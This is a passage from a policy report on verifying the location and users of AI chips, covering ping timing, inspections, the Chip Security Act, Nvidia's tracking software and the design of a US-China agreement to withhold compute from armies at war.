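The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied that they had around 100,000 H100s in stock in December 2024, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

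At least one party to a war has obtained many AI chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 of them, worth $300 million, reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. That is about 35 times the earlier estimate of 230 chips for transcribing Israel's intercepted calls.

A government can look for large flows of chips without anyone's permission by comparing two countries' customs records. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Some of the gap may come from customs services recording the same goods differently. The method is also slow, since Epoch AI published its comparison almost nine months after the period ended. It would miss most shipments to an army because they would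 be too small to stand out. At the H100's launch price, 300 chips cost about $10 million, or 0.3% of that gap.

### Timing a signal to a chip

Location verification means checking that a chip is where its owner says it is. Researchers favour ping-based or delay-based verification, which depends on how fast a signal can travel. Each chip holds a secret cryptographic key. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip uses its key to compute an answer that no other chip could give. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The server measures how long the answer takes to arrive.

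The signal has to travel out and back, so the chip's greatest possible distance from the server is:

distance = speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 200,000 km a second in optical fibre. If the answer comes back in 10 milliseconds, the limit is:

200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is probably much closer than that, because cables take indirect routes and every machine along the way adds a delay. Those delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is. A quick answer therefore rules out distant places, but a slow one proves very little. (Signals travel about one and a half times as fast through air or space, so a very cautious checker would set the limit at 1,500 km.)

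More servers narrow the area. If a second server 1,500 km from the first also gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be where the two circles overlap, an area at most 500 km wide and about 1,300 km long. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the policy research institute IAPS, describes this method as much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for export controls. A separate document with the same title, which draws on interviews with seven professors, cites research with a median error below 100 km, though that depends on having enough servers nearby.

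Response times can distinguish a war zone from a neighbouring country only if the places being compared are far enough apart. Abu Dhabi is about 3,400 km from Nyala, the RSF's headquarters in Darfur, so if a chip answers a server in Abu Dhabi within 34 milliseconds, the answer could not have come from Nyala by fibre. It would therefore be easy to check that chips sold to the Emirates had not moved to Darfur. Chad's capital, N'Djamena, is only about 1,100 km from Nyala, which lowers the limit to 11 milliseconds, but that is still practical with a good local server. The Congolese city of Goma adjoins the Rwandan city of Gisenyi, and no method with an error of tens of kilometres could tell them apart.

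In some regions, poor networks would cause more trouble than short distances. Internet traffic between neighbouring African countries sometimes travels through Europe, which adds thousands of kilometres to the route. A location check on a chip in N'Djamena could then rule out very little of the continent. That result would be inconclusive, not a sign of cheating. Putting trusted servers in or near the countries concerned would remedy this.

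### When a chip does not answer

Chips can stop responding for ordinary reasons. They may have failed, or be in a warehouse or a server under repair. Armies and governments also keep some data centres off the internet for security, and chips there would never respond.

Suppose a country has 300,000 chips and a supplier secretly sends 300 of them to a client at war, where they stop responding. At the 9% yearly failure rate used earlier, about 2,250 other chips would fail in the same month. A government that treated every unresponsive chip as diverted would be right about only 300 of the 2,550, or 12%.

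When chips stop responding to checks, a regulator could ask the owner to produce the broken ones. It could also look for patterns, since 300 chips in one room that stop responding on the same night are more suspicious than 300 scattered failures. The date of a chip's last response shows roughly when something happened to it, but not where it went. A draft of the Chip Security Act, a US bill on tracking chips, sensibly allows time for repairs. According to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), companies would have to report a chip when the checks fail to confirm that nobody has diverted it, but only after a reasonable time to fix it.

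A chip's answer to a location check does not fully prove where the chip is, because someone with physical access might extract its key and use it to answer from another place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in the hardware instead of by a stored key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. Most smugglers would probably lack the skill to extract a key, but a state laboratory might have it, and an agreement among supplier states would have to account for that.

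### Inspections and inventories

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared five ways of locating chips: visiting them, having owners mail them in, inspecting them by video, using inventory software, and using geolocation, which includes pings and GPS. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only visits and pings met all four criteria.

They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of visits and pings. Tavenner reports that visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. Feldgoise still said that pings have serious limitations, and he recommended visits as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious cases. He also said that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost of evading the checks would deter. The cost comparison may not apply to a military data centre kept off the internet,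 because pings can't reach it.

Inspection visits work best when the owner can't prepare. In testimony to the House science committee in 2025, Gregory Allen described smugglers who knew an inspection was coming and disguised other machines as the missing ones. Where the bill relies on inspections, it requires only "periodic" audits. Rehman criticises this because nuclear inspectors also make visits at random or at very short notice. Video inspections are cheaper, but Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warns that an owner could stage them or use AI to fake the video.

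An inspector with a full list of chips can check a random sample instead of every chip. If 300 of 300,000 are missing, each randomly chosen chip has a 0.1% chance of being one of them. The chance that a sample of n chips includes at least one missing chip is about 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% for 1,000 chips and 95% for 3,000. The cost of checking 3,000 chips would vary greatly, because they might fill a few rows in one large data centre or be spread across a hundred small ones.

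Even a large shortfall can be hard to interpret. Epoch AI quotes reporting that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's records of Megaspeed's sites accounted for only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 might have been in storage or on their way to a data centre. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that US and Singaporean authorities had been investigating for more than a year when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had counted every one. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A rival government without records or access to the sites would have little hope of settling such a question if an American company with both can't settle it publicly in a year.

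Chips are hardest to follow before anyone installs them, because pings reveal little during shipping and storage. US authorities have partly filled that gap by secretly putting trackers in some shipments they thought smugglers might divert to China, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Hidden trackers help the government that places them catch smugglers, but they would hardly reassure another government, which would have to take the results on trust.

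### Finding out who is using a chip

A chip can pass every location check while an unauthorized party uses it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. For Sudan, the most important case is a chip in Abu Dhabi, which would pass even if the RSF were using it.

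Only the data centre is well placed to find out who uses its chips. Before it opens an account, it can ask who the customer is, who owns and runs it, and what the work is for. Avellar recommends software that searches company filings for hidden links to barred organisations. A provider could also compare the stated purpose with the customer's known business and question any mismatch, such as a fruit importer asking for 200 AI chips. Avellar notes that the ownership search is useful before a sale but not for monitoring a customer afterwards.

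Providers have started to do more of these checks since the United States restricted remote access in November. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) advises companies to review who owns their customers and how much computing each customer gets. According to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, which relays a CNBC report, Nvidia has asked cloud companies to promise that barred companies won't use its chips remotely, but such a promise is easy to make.

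A cloud provider's billing records show how many chips customers use, for how long, and how much data they move. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates these records as usable now because providers already collect them. Software can also recognise some kinds of work from patterns in power and network use. In one set of tests, such software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

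Software that monitors how chips are used would be less useful in a war than for policing the largest AI developers. Armies use much of their compute to run models rather than train them. The same speech model might transcribe calls for a telephone company's complaints department or for an intelligence unit, with much the same pattern of chip use. The customer's identity would usually be better evidence of military use than the chips' activity, unless the provider read the customer's data, which few governments would allow.

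Electricity use reveals even less at this scale. Ansari cites the training of BLOOM, a large language model, which used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 150 kilowatts, roughly what a large supermarket uses. The 230 chips in the transcription example would draw about 230 kilowatts before cooling. Satellites with infrared cameras can find an undeclared data centre with many thousands of chips, but they would probably miss a small room of servers inside an ordinary building.

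### Meters and locks built into chips

Researchers have also proposed adding devices to the chip itself. Ansari reviews 20 technical measures and rates each as deployable now, near-term, needing research, or speculative. Five of them are relevant to military use.

| Measure | What it could reveal | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records | How much compute each customer uses at one provider | Deployable now |
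| Software that recognises types of work | Whether a customer is training a model | Deployable now with cooperative users; near-term against evasion |
| Electricity monitoring | Large data centres | Deployable now for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI work |
| Identity checks on customers | Who is renting, and who owns the renter | Near-term |
| A meter on the chip | How many calculations the chip has done | Needs research |

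One design for a meter would put 10,000 tiny security circuits on each chip, each with a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all 10,000 would use less than 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Another design would put a separate processor between the chip and the outside world, inside a sealed case, to monitor everything that goes in and out. This second design is easier to protect physically, but a single successful attack would defeat it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

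The H100 already has counters that record calculations and data transfers. Using them would be the cheapest option, but Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest protection against a hostile owner.

Offline licensing would go further than metering, because a chip would stop working properly unless its digital licence was renewed from time to time. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists it among several ways to enforce export rules after delivery. In a war, a supplier could cut off an army by not renewing its licences, which would remove much of the advantage of owning chips over renting them. Few armies would therefore buy such chips willingly, and those that could get Huawei's chips without the feature would presumably choose them instead.

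Ansari cites an estimate that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop hardware of this kind, and another four years to get it into wide use. If work began at the end of 2026, the hardware would reach wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Many chips without it would still be running then.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the Senate had included the act in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual US defence bill, in November, and the Trump administration had discussed it with lawmakers but not endorsed it. Unnamed sources told Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking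 Committee, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to put the act in the bill's final text. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

The act would require chipmakers to track advanced chips abroad and tell the government if they suspected that any had reached barred users, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Department would choose among roughly four options, including pings and on-site audits. Eastland's sources said that the bill had changed little since then, but the final text might still differ.

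Under the March version, the first checks would be compulsory within a year, by about December 2027. The department would have two years to assess stronger measures and up to two more to require them, so they might not be required until the end of 2030. The checks are meant to detect chips diverted to "destinations of concern". Lawmakers had China in mind, and the act would help in other wars only if that phrase covered the countries fighting them.

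An industry group that includes Nvidia had said that tracking chips was untested and might be technically impossible. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* responds with a demonstration that a few software engineers built in several weeks from existing software and ran on an H100. The demonstration makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible, and it suggests that companies could add the function to some chips they have already exported. But a test on one chip with a cooperative owner doesn't show that the method would work on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners might resist.

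Nvidia also objected that tracking could give outsiders a hidden way into its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that ping software would confirm only a chip's approximate region, without revealing its data or calculations. CSIS, a Washington think tank, asks in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* whether foreign buyers would keep trusting American technology that contains such controls. That seems the more serious worry, because buyers who distrust the software could choose other suppliers even if they are wrong about what it does.

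A shortage of staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may matter as much as the law, because BIS would have to act on whatever the checks found. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that BIS's limited resources have already made it almost impossible to stop smugglers. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in 2027, but Avellar expects that would still be too little.

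### Nvidia's own tracking

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone had diverted AI chips. On 30 November 2026, days before he was due to face senators, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI computing to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

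The customer installs a small program on its servers, and the program sends information about the chips to a service Nvidia runs. The customer can then prove to BIS auditors which chips it has and where they are. On the two newest generations of chip, the program also uses cryptography to confirm that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Jacobs reported in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software was voluntary when Nvidia first released it and could not switch a chip off. Jacobs thought it would do little against smuggling because operators could decline to use it.

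Making the software compulsory answers that criticism for the companies the rule covers. But Nvidia has not given a start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for refusing. The software runs on more than 100,000 chips, which would make up only about 1% of the world's AI compute even if they were all as powerful as the B300. The rule doesn't appear to cover a data centre that a foreign army runs for itself.

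### Whether a rival would believe the results

The US government could use Nvidia's checks to monitor Nvidia's customers, but Russia and China could not rely on them to monitor the US government. Nvidia holds the list of which chips exist and which keys belong to them, so Washington could arrange to leave a client's chips off it. The Chinese government could do the same with Huawei. In an agreement between rival suppliers, each side's companies would be checking on their own government's behalf, so the other side would have good reason to ignore a clean report.

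No rival government appears to have accepted checks of this kind. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in one of its chips, after American lawmakers called for tracking. The suspicion has some basis, because Fleet Intelligence records how heavily chips are used and how much power they draw, which could show when a military data centre was unusually busy. Anyone can read the program's code, which should ease some fears, but the information still goes to a company in the United States.

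Pings have the advantage that each country can time them itself. Because no signal travels faster than light, China could put its own server in a neutral country and use an American chip's response time to limit how far away the chip could be, without relying on Nvidia's measurements. It would still need an honest list of chips and keys, and could test that list only by comparing it with factory records or sending inspectors. Avellar suggests that accredited private auditors could do some of this work for BIS, but no accreditation system exists yet, even for American export controls. Inspectors from a third country might be easier to accept; in 1937, Portugal refused international observers but admitted British ones.

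Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves traces, which is the standard nuclear inspectors apply. That greatly lowers the technical demands. But it helps only if inspectors can examine the hardware, and a supplier secretly helping a client could delay them for weeks by disputing access.

How soon a rival learned of a breach would depend mostly on the kind of breach. The times below are rough inferences from the cases and methods described so far.

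| What the supplier does | How a rival would probably find out | How long it might take |
|---|---|---|
| Ships thousands of chips, with a shared ping system | Chips stop answering, or answer from the wrong place | Days to weeks, and longer if someone must inspect |
| Ships thousands of chips, with no shared checks | Customs records, journalists or a prosecution | About nine months to several years |
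| Ships a few hundred chips, with random inspections | A shortfall at the next visit | Up to the interval between visits |
| Lends a few hundred chips remotely | A provider that investigates and reports, or a leak | Days at best; more than three years for Unit 8200's archive |

Spying could shorten any of these times. A government that intercepts a rival's messages or has a source inside a cloud company might learn of a rented account the week it opens. It would then have to decide whether to accuse the supplier. Publishing the evidence could expose the source, but other governments might not believe an accusation made without evidence.

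## The terms a compute-supply agreement would need

Suppliers would have to agree on what counts as a breach before they could decide how to respond to one. No known proposal sets such terms, so the terms below are this report's own analysis, based on compute proposals with other aims, export-control groups and past embargoes.

### What carries over from plans to limit AI development

Most proposals for international agreements on compute aim to limit the development of advanced AI. Ansari summarises one by Belfield that includes an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under the NPT, most members gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear technology.

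*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of computation. States would register chips, trace them from factory to data centre, check customers, and limit exports and production. The chips would also have built-in limits on their use.

The paper mentions thresholds of 10²⁵ calculations for one training run and 10²⁰ calculations per second for a cluster, or about 101,000 H100s. An army with the 230 chips from the earlier transcription example, running at 40% of their rated speed, would need about three and a half years to reach the training threshold. Thresholds designed for leading AI developers would therefore miss nearly everything an army does with AI compute.

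The register, the tracing and the customer checks would be useful in an agreement about wars. So would the NPT's bargain, because members could offer chips to a third state in return for a promise not to lend them to a warring party. The motive for a pause on AI development applies less well to wars. Supporters of a pause think it would protect everyone from a shared danger, whereas a supplier that stops helping its client may be letting its rival's client win. But the United States and China would give up much less by withholding a few hundred chips from a distant army than by limiting their own companies.

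### Which states would have to join

The United States and China matter most, since either could supply what the other withheld. If China stayed outside the agreement, a client that American companies refused could turn to Huawei, much as Egypt turned to Czechoslovakia for arms in 1955.

An agreement is easier to form with a small group of states. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began in 1975, when seven states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in London after India tested a nuclear device. It now has 48 members, including China, which joined in 2004. Starting with more states would cover regional powers, which are often the most eager suppliers and need only a data centre to supply compute. Alternatively, the United States and China could sign first and then require regional states to make the same promise before buying their chips.

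Taiwan would need special treatment, because China would not sign an agreement that Taiwan joined as a state. The World Trade Organization solved a similar problem by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory". US law also already covers most of the AI chips made by the Taiwanese company TSMC.

No government would promise to withhold compute from its own army, so the agreement could cover only wars in which no member was fighting. That would exclude the war in Ukraine if Russia joined. Members should decide whether a war is covered based on who is fighting on the day a restriction starts. Otherwise, a supplier could later escape the restriction by sending troops.

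The United States and China have begun to discuss AI, but they have concentrated on other dangers. They held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in New York in September 2026, led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to 央视新闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) then reported that they would meet again in November and open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

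US-China talks on AI have produced little so far. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the summit, he said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how this would work or who would monitor it. China's account of the summit mentioned human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It also did not directly mention the wars in Iran or Ukraine, according to HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*.

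The next dialogue was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but there seems to be no public account of its outcome. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked what would count as an "incident" and who would be at each end of the channel. The two governments have announced nothing about compute for other countries' wars.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the newspaper that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former US security official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A promise about third countries' armies would be narrower than the treaty Chan had in mind, but would still require considerably more trust than an emergency telephone line.

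### When a restriction starts, and against whom

A UN Security Council decision would bind even states that had not signed the agreement, but a permanent member could veto it to protect a client state.

An automatic test would avoid the vote. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research project, classifies a conflict as a war once it causes 1,000 battle deaths in a year. A rule tied to that threshold would be hard to block, but it would take effect late. A supplier that saw deaths nearing the threshold could fill its client's data centre before the rule applied.

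Officials can also avoid an automatic rule they dislike. The US Neutrality Act of 1935 required an arms embargo on both sides once the president proclaimed that a war existed. When Japan invaded China in 1937, Franklin Roosevelt issued no proclamation, because an embargo would have hurt China more than Japan.

A panel of experts could respond to such differences if the states it judged could not block its work. The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission has existed since 1991, but it needs the consent of the states concerned and carried out its first mission only in 2017. Under the WTO's tougher rule, a panel's ruling on a trade dispute takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But a losing state can still stall a ruling by appealing, because the WTO has had no working appeals body since 2019, as the United States has blocked the appointment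 of new judges.

The least bad choice is probably a panel that must rule within 30 days of a published death count. Its ruling would take effect unless every member objected, so neither supplier could block a ruling against its client alone. Great powers are unlikely to accept this when an ally's survival is at stake.

The suppliers would also have to choose whether to restrict one side or both. In 1935 the League of Nations found that Italy had attacked Ethiopia unlawfully, and about 50 states agreed to stop selling arms to Italy while leaving Ethiopia free to buy them. Restricting only the aggressor has moral appeal, but in a civil war rival suppliers will rarely agree on who the aggressor is, and the condemned side's supplier won't sign. The Security Council did not have to decide who was to blame when it banned arms sales to both Ethiopia and Eritrea in May 2000.

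A ban applied equally to both sides would still favour a side that already owned chips. One alternative is to let both sides reach the same ceiling, so that rebels could rent as many chips as the government owned. After the Bosnian war, the Florence agreement of 1996 limited heavy weapons in the ratio of five for Yugoslavia to two each for Croatia and Bosnia, and the parties destroyed more than 6,000 weapons. But those parties were at peace and had signed the agreement, while a government at war that had promised nothing would have no reason to let anyone count its chips.

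### Which chips, rentals and models to restrict

Members could ban all shipments of data-centre AI chips to the warring parties, along with spare parts and servicing for the chips they already have. Exempting small shipments would defeat the purpose, because a few hundred chips can meet most of an army's needs.

Providers should rent no compute to known military users or their front companies. Any other customer based in the country at war, or controlled from it, could rent perhaps 50 H100s before its provider had to investigate and report it. An army that evaded the ban and rented 50 H100s would need more than four and a half years to transcribe an archive the size of Israel's. Providers would have to add up each customer's use across companies, which the American limit does not require.

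Counting chips doesn't work for hosted models, so a rule for them would have to name users and cover companies that resell access. It could not cover open-weight models.

The hardest choice is whether to cover the processors inside drones. Leaving them out would exempt the compute that has most directly killed people in Ukraine. Including them would commit members to controlling cheap modules that smugglers already move in small lots, and each one found in a newly wrecked drone would look like a breach of the agreement. Existing controls on drones and their parts are probably a better way to restrict them.

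Rivals could apply numbers like these more easily than a test of military purpose, but the numbers would go out of date. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel meet regularly to revise thresholds. They note that the European Commission can update the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act without full approval from the European Parliament. A compute agreement could let a technical panel adjust the numbers each year unless both the United States and China objected.

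### How suppliers share refusals

If a government refuses a sale, a company in another country may make it instead. Export-control groups try to prevent this by telling their members about refusals.

The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates 42 states' controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. The United States and Russia are members, but China, Israel and the United Arab Emirates are not. When a member refuses to license a sale of one of the more sensitive dual-use goods, it must tell the others within 60 days. The others may still make the sale. If one of them approves an essentially identical sale within three years of the refusal, it must report that within 60 days too, but the goods may have arrived by then.

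If one NSG member has refused to approve a sale of dual-use goods, the group's no-undercut rule requires other members to consult it before approving an essentially identical sale. The second government learns why the first one refused, and may learn something new about the buyer, but it still makes its own decision. The European Union has a similar rule for arms exports, which also requires a member that goes ahead with the sale to explain its reasons.

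None of these rules gives a member a veto. CoCom, a Cold War group of the United States and its allies, let any member block certain sales to the Soviet bloc. Even so, Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, secretly sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

The effect of no-undercut rules is hard to measure, because members keep refusals confidential and a sale that never happened leaves little evidence. Even members that support the system don't always report their refusals. In 2002 the US Government Accountability Office found that the United States had failed to notify the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological goods, of 27 refusals.

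Consultation can't stop a determined member either. Russia sent nuclear fuel to India's Tarapur plant in 2001 although most other NSG members objected. After China joined the group, it agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan and argued that an earlier deal covered them. Both disputes concerned the group's main export conditions, but a supplier that ignores its partners on those is unlikely to turn down a sale because a partner refused it. Outsiders did even more harm. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan supplied nuclear equipment to Libya through a factory in Malaysia and traders in Dubai, and neither Malaysia nor the Emirates belonged to the NSG.

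No-undercut rules are therefore most useful against ignorance and commercial competition, which cause much of the problem with rented compute. If providers reported the customers they refused and governments shared the names, the next provider a refused customer approached would at least know who it was dealing with.

The rule would need three changes to cover compute rentals. Most rentals don't require a licence, so governments would first have to require providers to report refusals. Sixty days is too long when a customer can open an account in minutes, and two days would be more reasonable. Members would also have to define an "identical" sale by who benefits from it, because an army can quickly switch to a new front company.

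A list of refused customers could backfire by showing a dishonest member which buyers were desperate. It could also reveal what the refusing government's spies knew. Members could reduce the second risk by giving names without reasons, though a name alone would be less persuasive.

The new US–China incident channel might carry such messages, although neither government has suggested this. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems for companies to report incidents, and then a shared threshold for notifying each other. Sharing reports of refused customers would require the same two steps.

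### Third states and civilian users

Members can influence a state outside the agreement through what it buys from them. The European Union already requires exporters of certain sensitive goods to forbid their customers from re-exporting them to Russia. A contract for AI chips could similarly forbid the buyer from renting them to a party under restriction, and let the seller stop deliveries and servicing if the buyer did so. Members could also offer rewards, as the United States did during the Cold War when it eased export licensing for non-members of CoCom, such as Switzerland, that adopted similar controls.

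Third states would object to foreigners choosing their customers. China might object more strongly, because many of its companies rent compute abroad. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that such rentals would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. China's commerce ministry says the American restrictions of November violate understandings between the two presidents. If a condition on third states also covered ordinary Chinese companies, China would see it as the same restrictions under another name. The condition should therefore cover only the warring parties and those acting for them.

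Civilians in a country at war need compute too. Hospitals may use it to read scans, and relief agencies may use it to plan deliveries or translate. In 2022 the Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from the asset freezes in its sanctions, after aid groups complained that banks were refusing to handle their money.

Broad exemptions invite abuse, however. The UN's oil-for-food programme let Iraq sell oil to buy civilian goods while under sanctions. A 2005 inquiry found that more than 2,200 companies had paid Saddam Hussein's government about $1.8 billion in illegal surcharges and kickbacks.

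For compute, members could limit the risk by letting civilians rent chips and use hosted models, but not receive shipments of chips. If an army took over a hospital's account, the provider could close it, whereas a supplier could not get back a server it had already shipped. But the hospital would lose its service whenever its internet connection failed, so an exception for a small local machine might be justified.

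### Responding to a breach

Suppliers would have to start with inventories, random inspections and providers' own records. Ansari warns that chipmaking may spread to more countries before better verification hardware is ready. Argentina and Brazil offer an encouraging precedent. Since the early 1990s, a joint agency has sent each country's inspectors to the other's nuclear sites. Both countries had already decided to end their nuclear rivalry, which made mutual inspections much easier.

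If any breach ended the agreement, members would have a strong reason to comply, but one careless company could destroy it. A graded response would begin with a private question and ten days to answer. If a company had acted alone, its government would close the customer's account and name the customer. If the government denied the breach, a panel would investigate for 30 days. If the panel found a breach, the other supplier could send its own client as much compute as the violator had sent. After a second breach, the other supplier could leave the agreement at once. The WTO similarly permits retaliation equal to the harm done.

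However, each step gives a cheater more time. Suppose detection takes six months and the graded response, with arguments over access, takes another three. In the repeated contest described earlier, with a six-month delay, restraint lasts only if the suppliers expect at least about 16 months of further rivalry. A nine-month delay raises that to almost 24 months. Members could recover some of this time by letting the accuser provisionally match the alleged supply while the panel worked, but a supplier could then use a false accusation as an excuse to arm a client.

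### When an outsider supplies, and when the restriction ends

If a non-member starts supplying compute to one side, the member that backs the other side will want to respond. If the agreement doesn't release that member from any of its commitments, its client would be left at a disadvantage because the members are holding back. But if the agreement releases all members completely, one small outside seller could end it, and a member might secretly arrange such a sale to escape its promise.

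The naval treaty that the United States, Britain and France signed in London in 1936 capped battleships at 35,000 tons but let members build larger ones if an outsider did. After Japan refused to reveal its building plans, the three countries raised the limit to 45,000 tons in 1938. A compute agreement could similarly let a member match the number of chips an outsider supplied, after a panel had confirmed that number and who paid for the chips.

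How a restriction ends determines who benefits from a deadlock. The Security Council's embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea lapsed after 12 months, as planned, and by then the two countries had made peace. Its sanctions on Iraq had no end date, so any permanent member could keep them in place with a veto, and most lasted almost 13 years. A fixed term is safer for the suppliers but encourages a losing party to wait for it to expire. A six-month term that members renewed by majority vote would avoid both a permanent ban and a single state's veto. The restriction should also continue for some months after a ceasefire, since a ceasefire is a convenient time to rearm.

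Members would also want a right to withdraw, with enough notice for others to prepare. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended it one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, and claimed in 2003 that it needed to wait only one more day. A compute agreement should state that the full notice period starts again if a member suspends its withdrawal and later resumes it.

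### An invented civil war

Suppose state A backs a government, state B backs the rebels fighting it, and both states have signed the agreement. The government owns 200 AI chips, and the rebels rent 300 from a company in B. A neighbour, N, which is not a member, owns 5,000 chips. It bought them from A's companies before the agreement existed, so its contracts contain no terms about warring parties.

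In month 0, a panel finds that a civil war has begun. A stops its shipments, and B closes the rebels' account. The ban applies equally to both sides, but it leaves the government with nearly all its compute and the rebels with none.

By month 3 the rebels are close to defeat. B thinks they have a 15% chance of surviving the year, or 25% if they get their 300 chips back. If B values their survival at 100, the chips are worth 10 to B.

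| What B could do | When help would arrive | How A might find out |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw with three months' notice | Month 6 | B announces it |
| Ship 300 chips | Month 4 or 5, if the rebels have a safe building | A location check or inspection within weeks |
| Lend chips in its own data centre | Within days | A leak or spying, with a trail leading directly to B |
| Pay for an account in N | Within days | A leak or spying, with a trail leading to a trading company |

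B pays a trading company to rent 300 chips in N. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, six months' rental costs about $2.6 million, which is trivial for a state. The term on third states is the first to fail because it covers only new sales of chips, even though members wrote it to stop this kind of supply.

In month 9, A learns of the account from an intercepted message that it doesn't want to publish. B denies any connection and argues that N is an outsider, so the release term applies and nobody has broken a promise. If the panel can't prove who paid, B's argument holds under the agreement's wording, and A may send the government 300 chips.

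Matching would not have deterred B, because it would at most have taken away the 10 that B hoped to gain, and only after the rebels had received six months of help. If B had expected an even chance of discovery, the penalty would have had to exceed 20 to outweigh that gain. A would have needed to threaten something outside the war, such as trade, and might have been unwilling to risk it.

N is much easier to persuade. It earns about $5.3 million a year from the account. If being unable to buy more chips would cost it $100 million, it should close the account once it thinks a cut-off is more than about 5% likely. But if N's chips had come from B, A could not have threatened to cut it off.

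Suppose N closes the account in month 10. The rebels are close to defeat again, and B can withdraw, lend them chips from its own data centre, or let them lose. The ceiling described earlier would have let the rebels openly rent 200 chips, as many as the government owned, so B would have had less to gain by cheating. However, someone would have had to count the government's chips.

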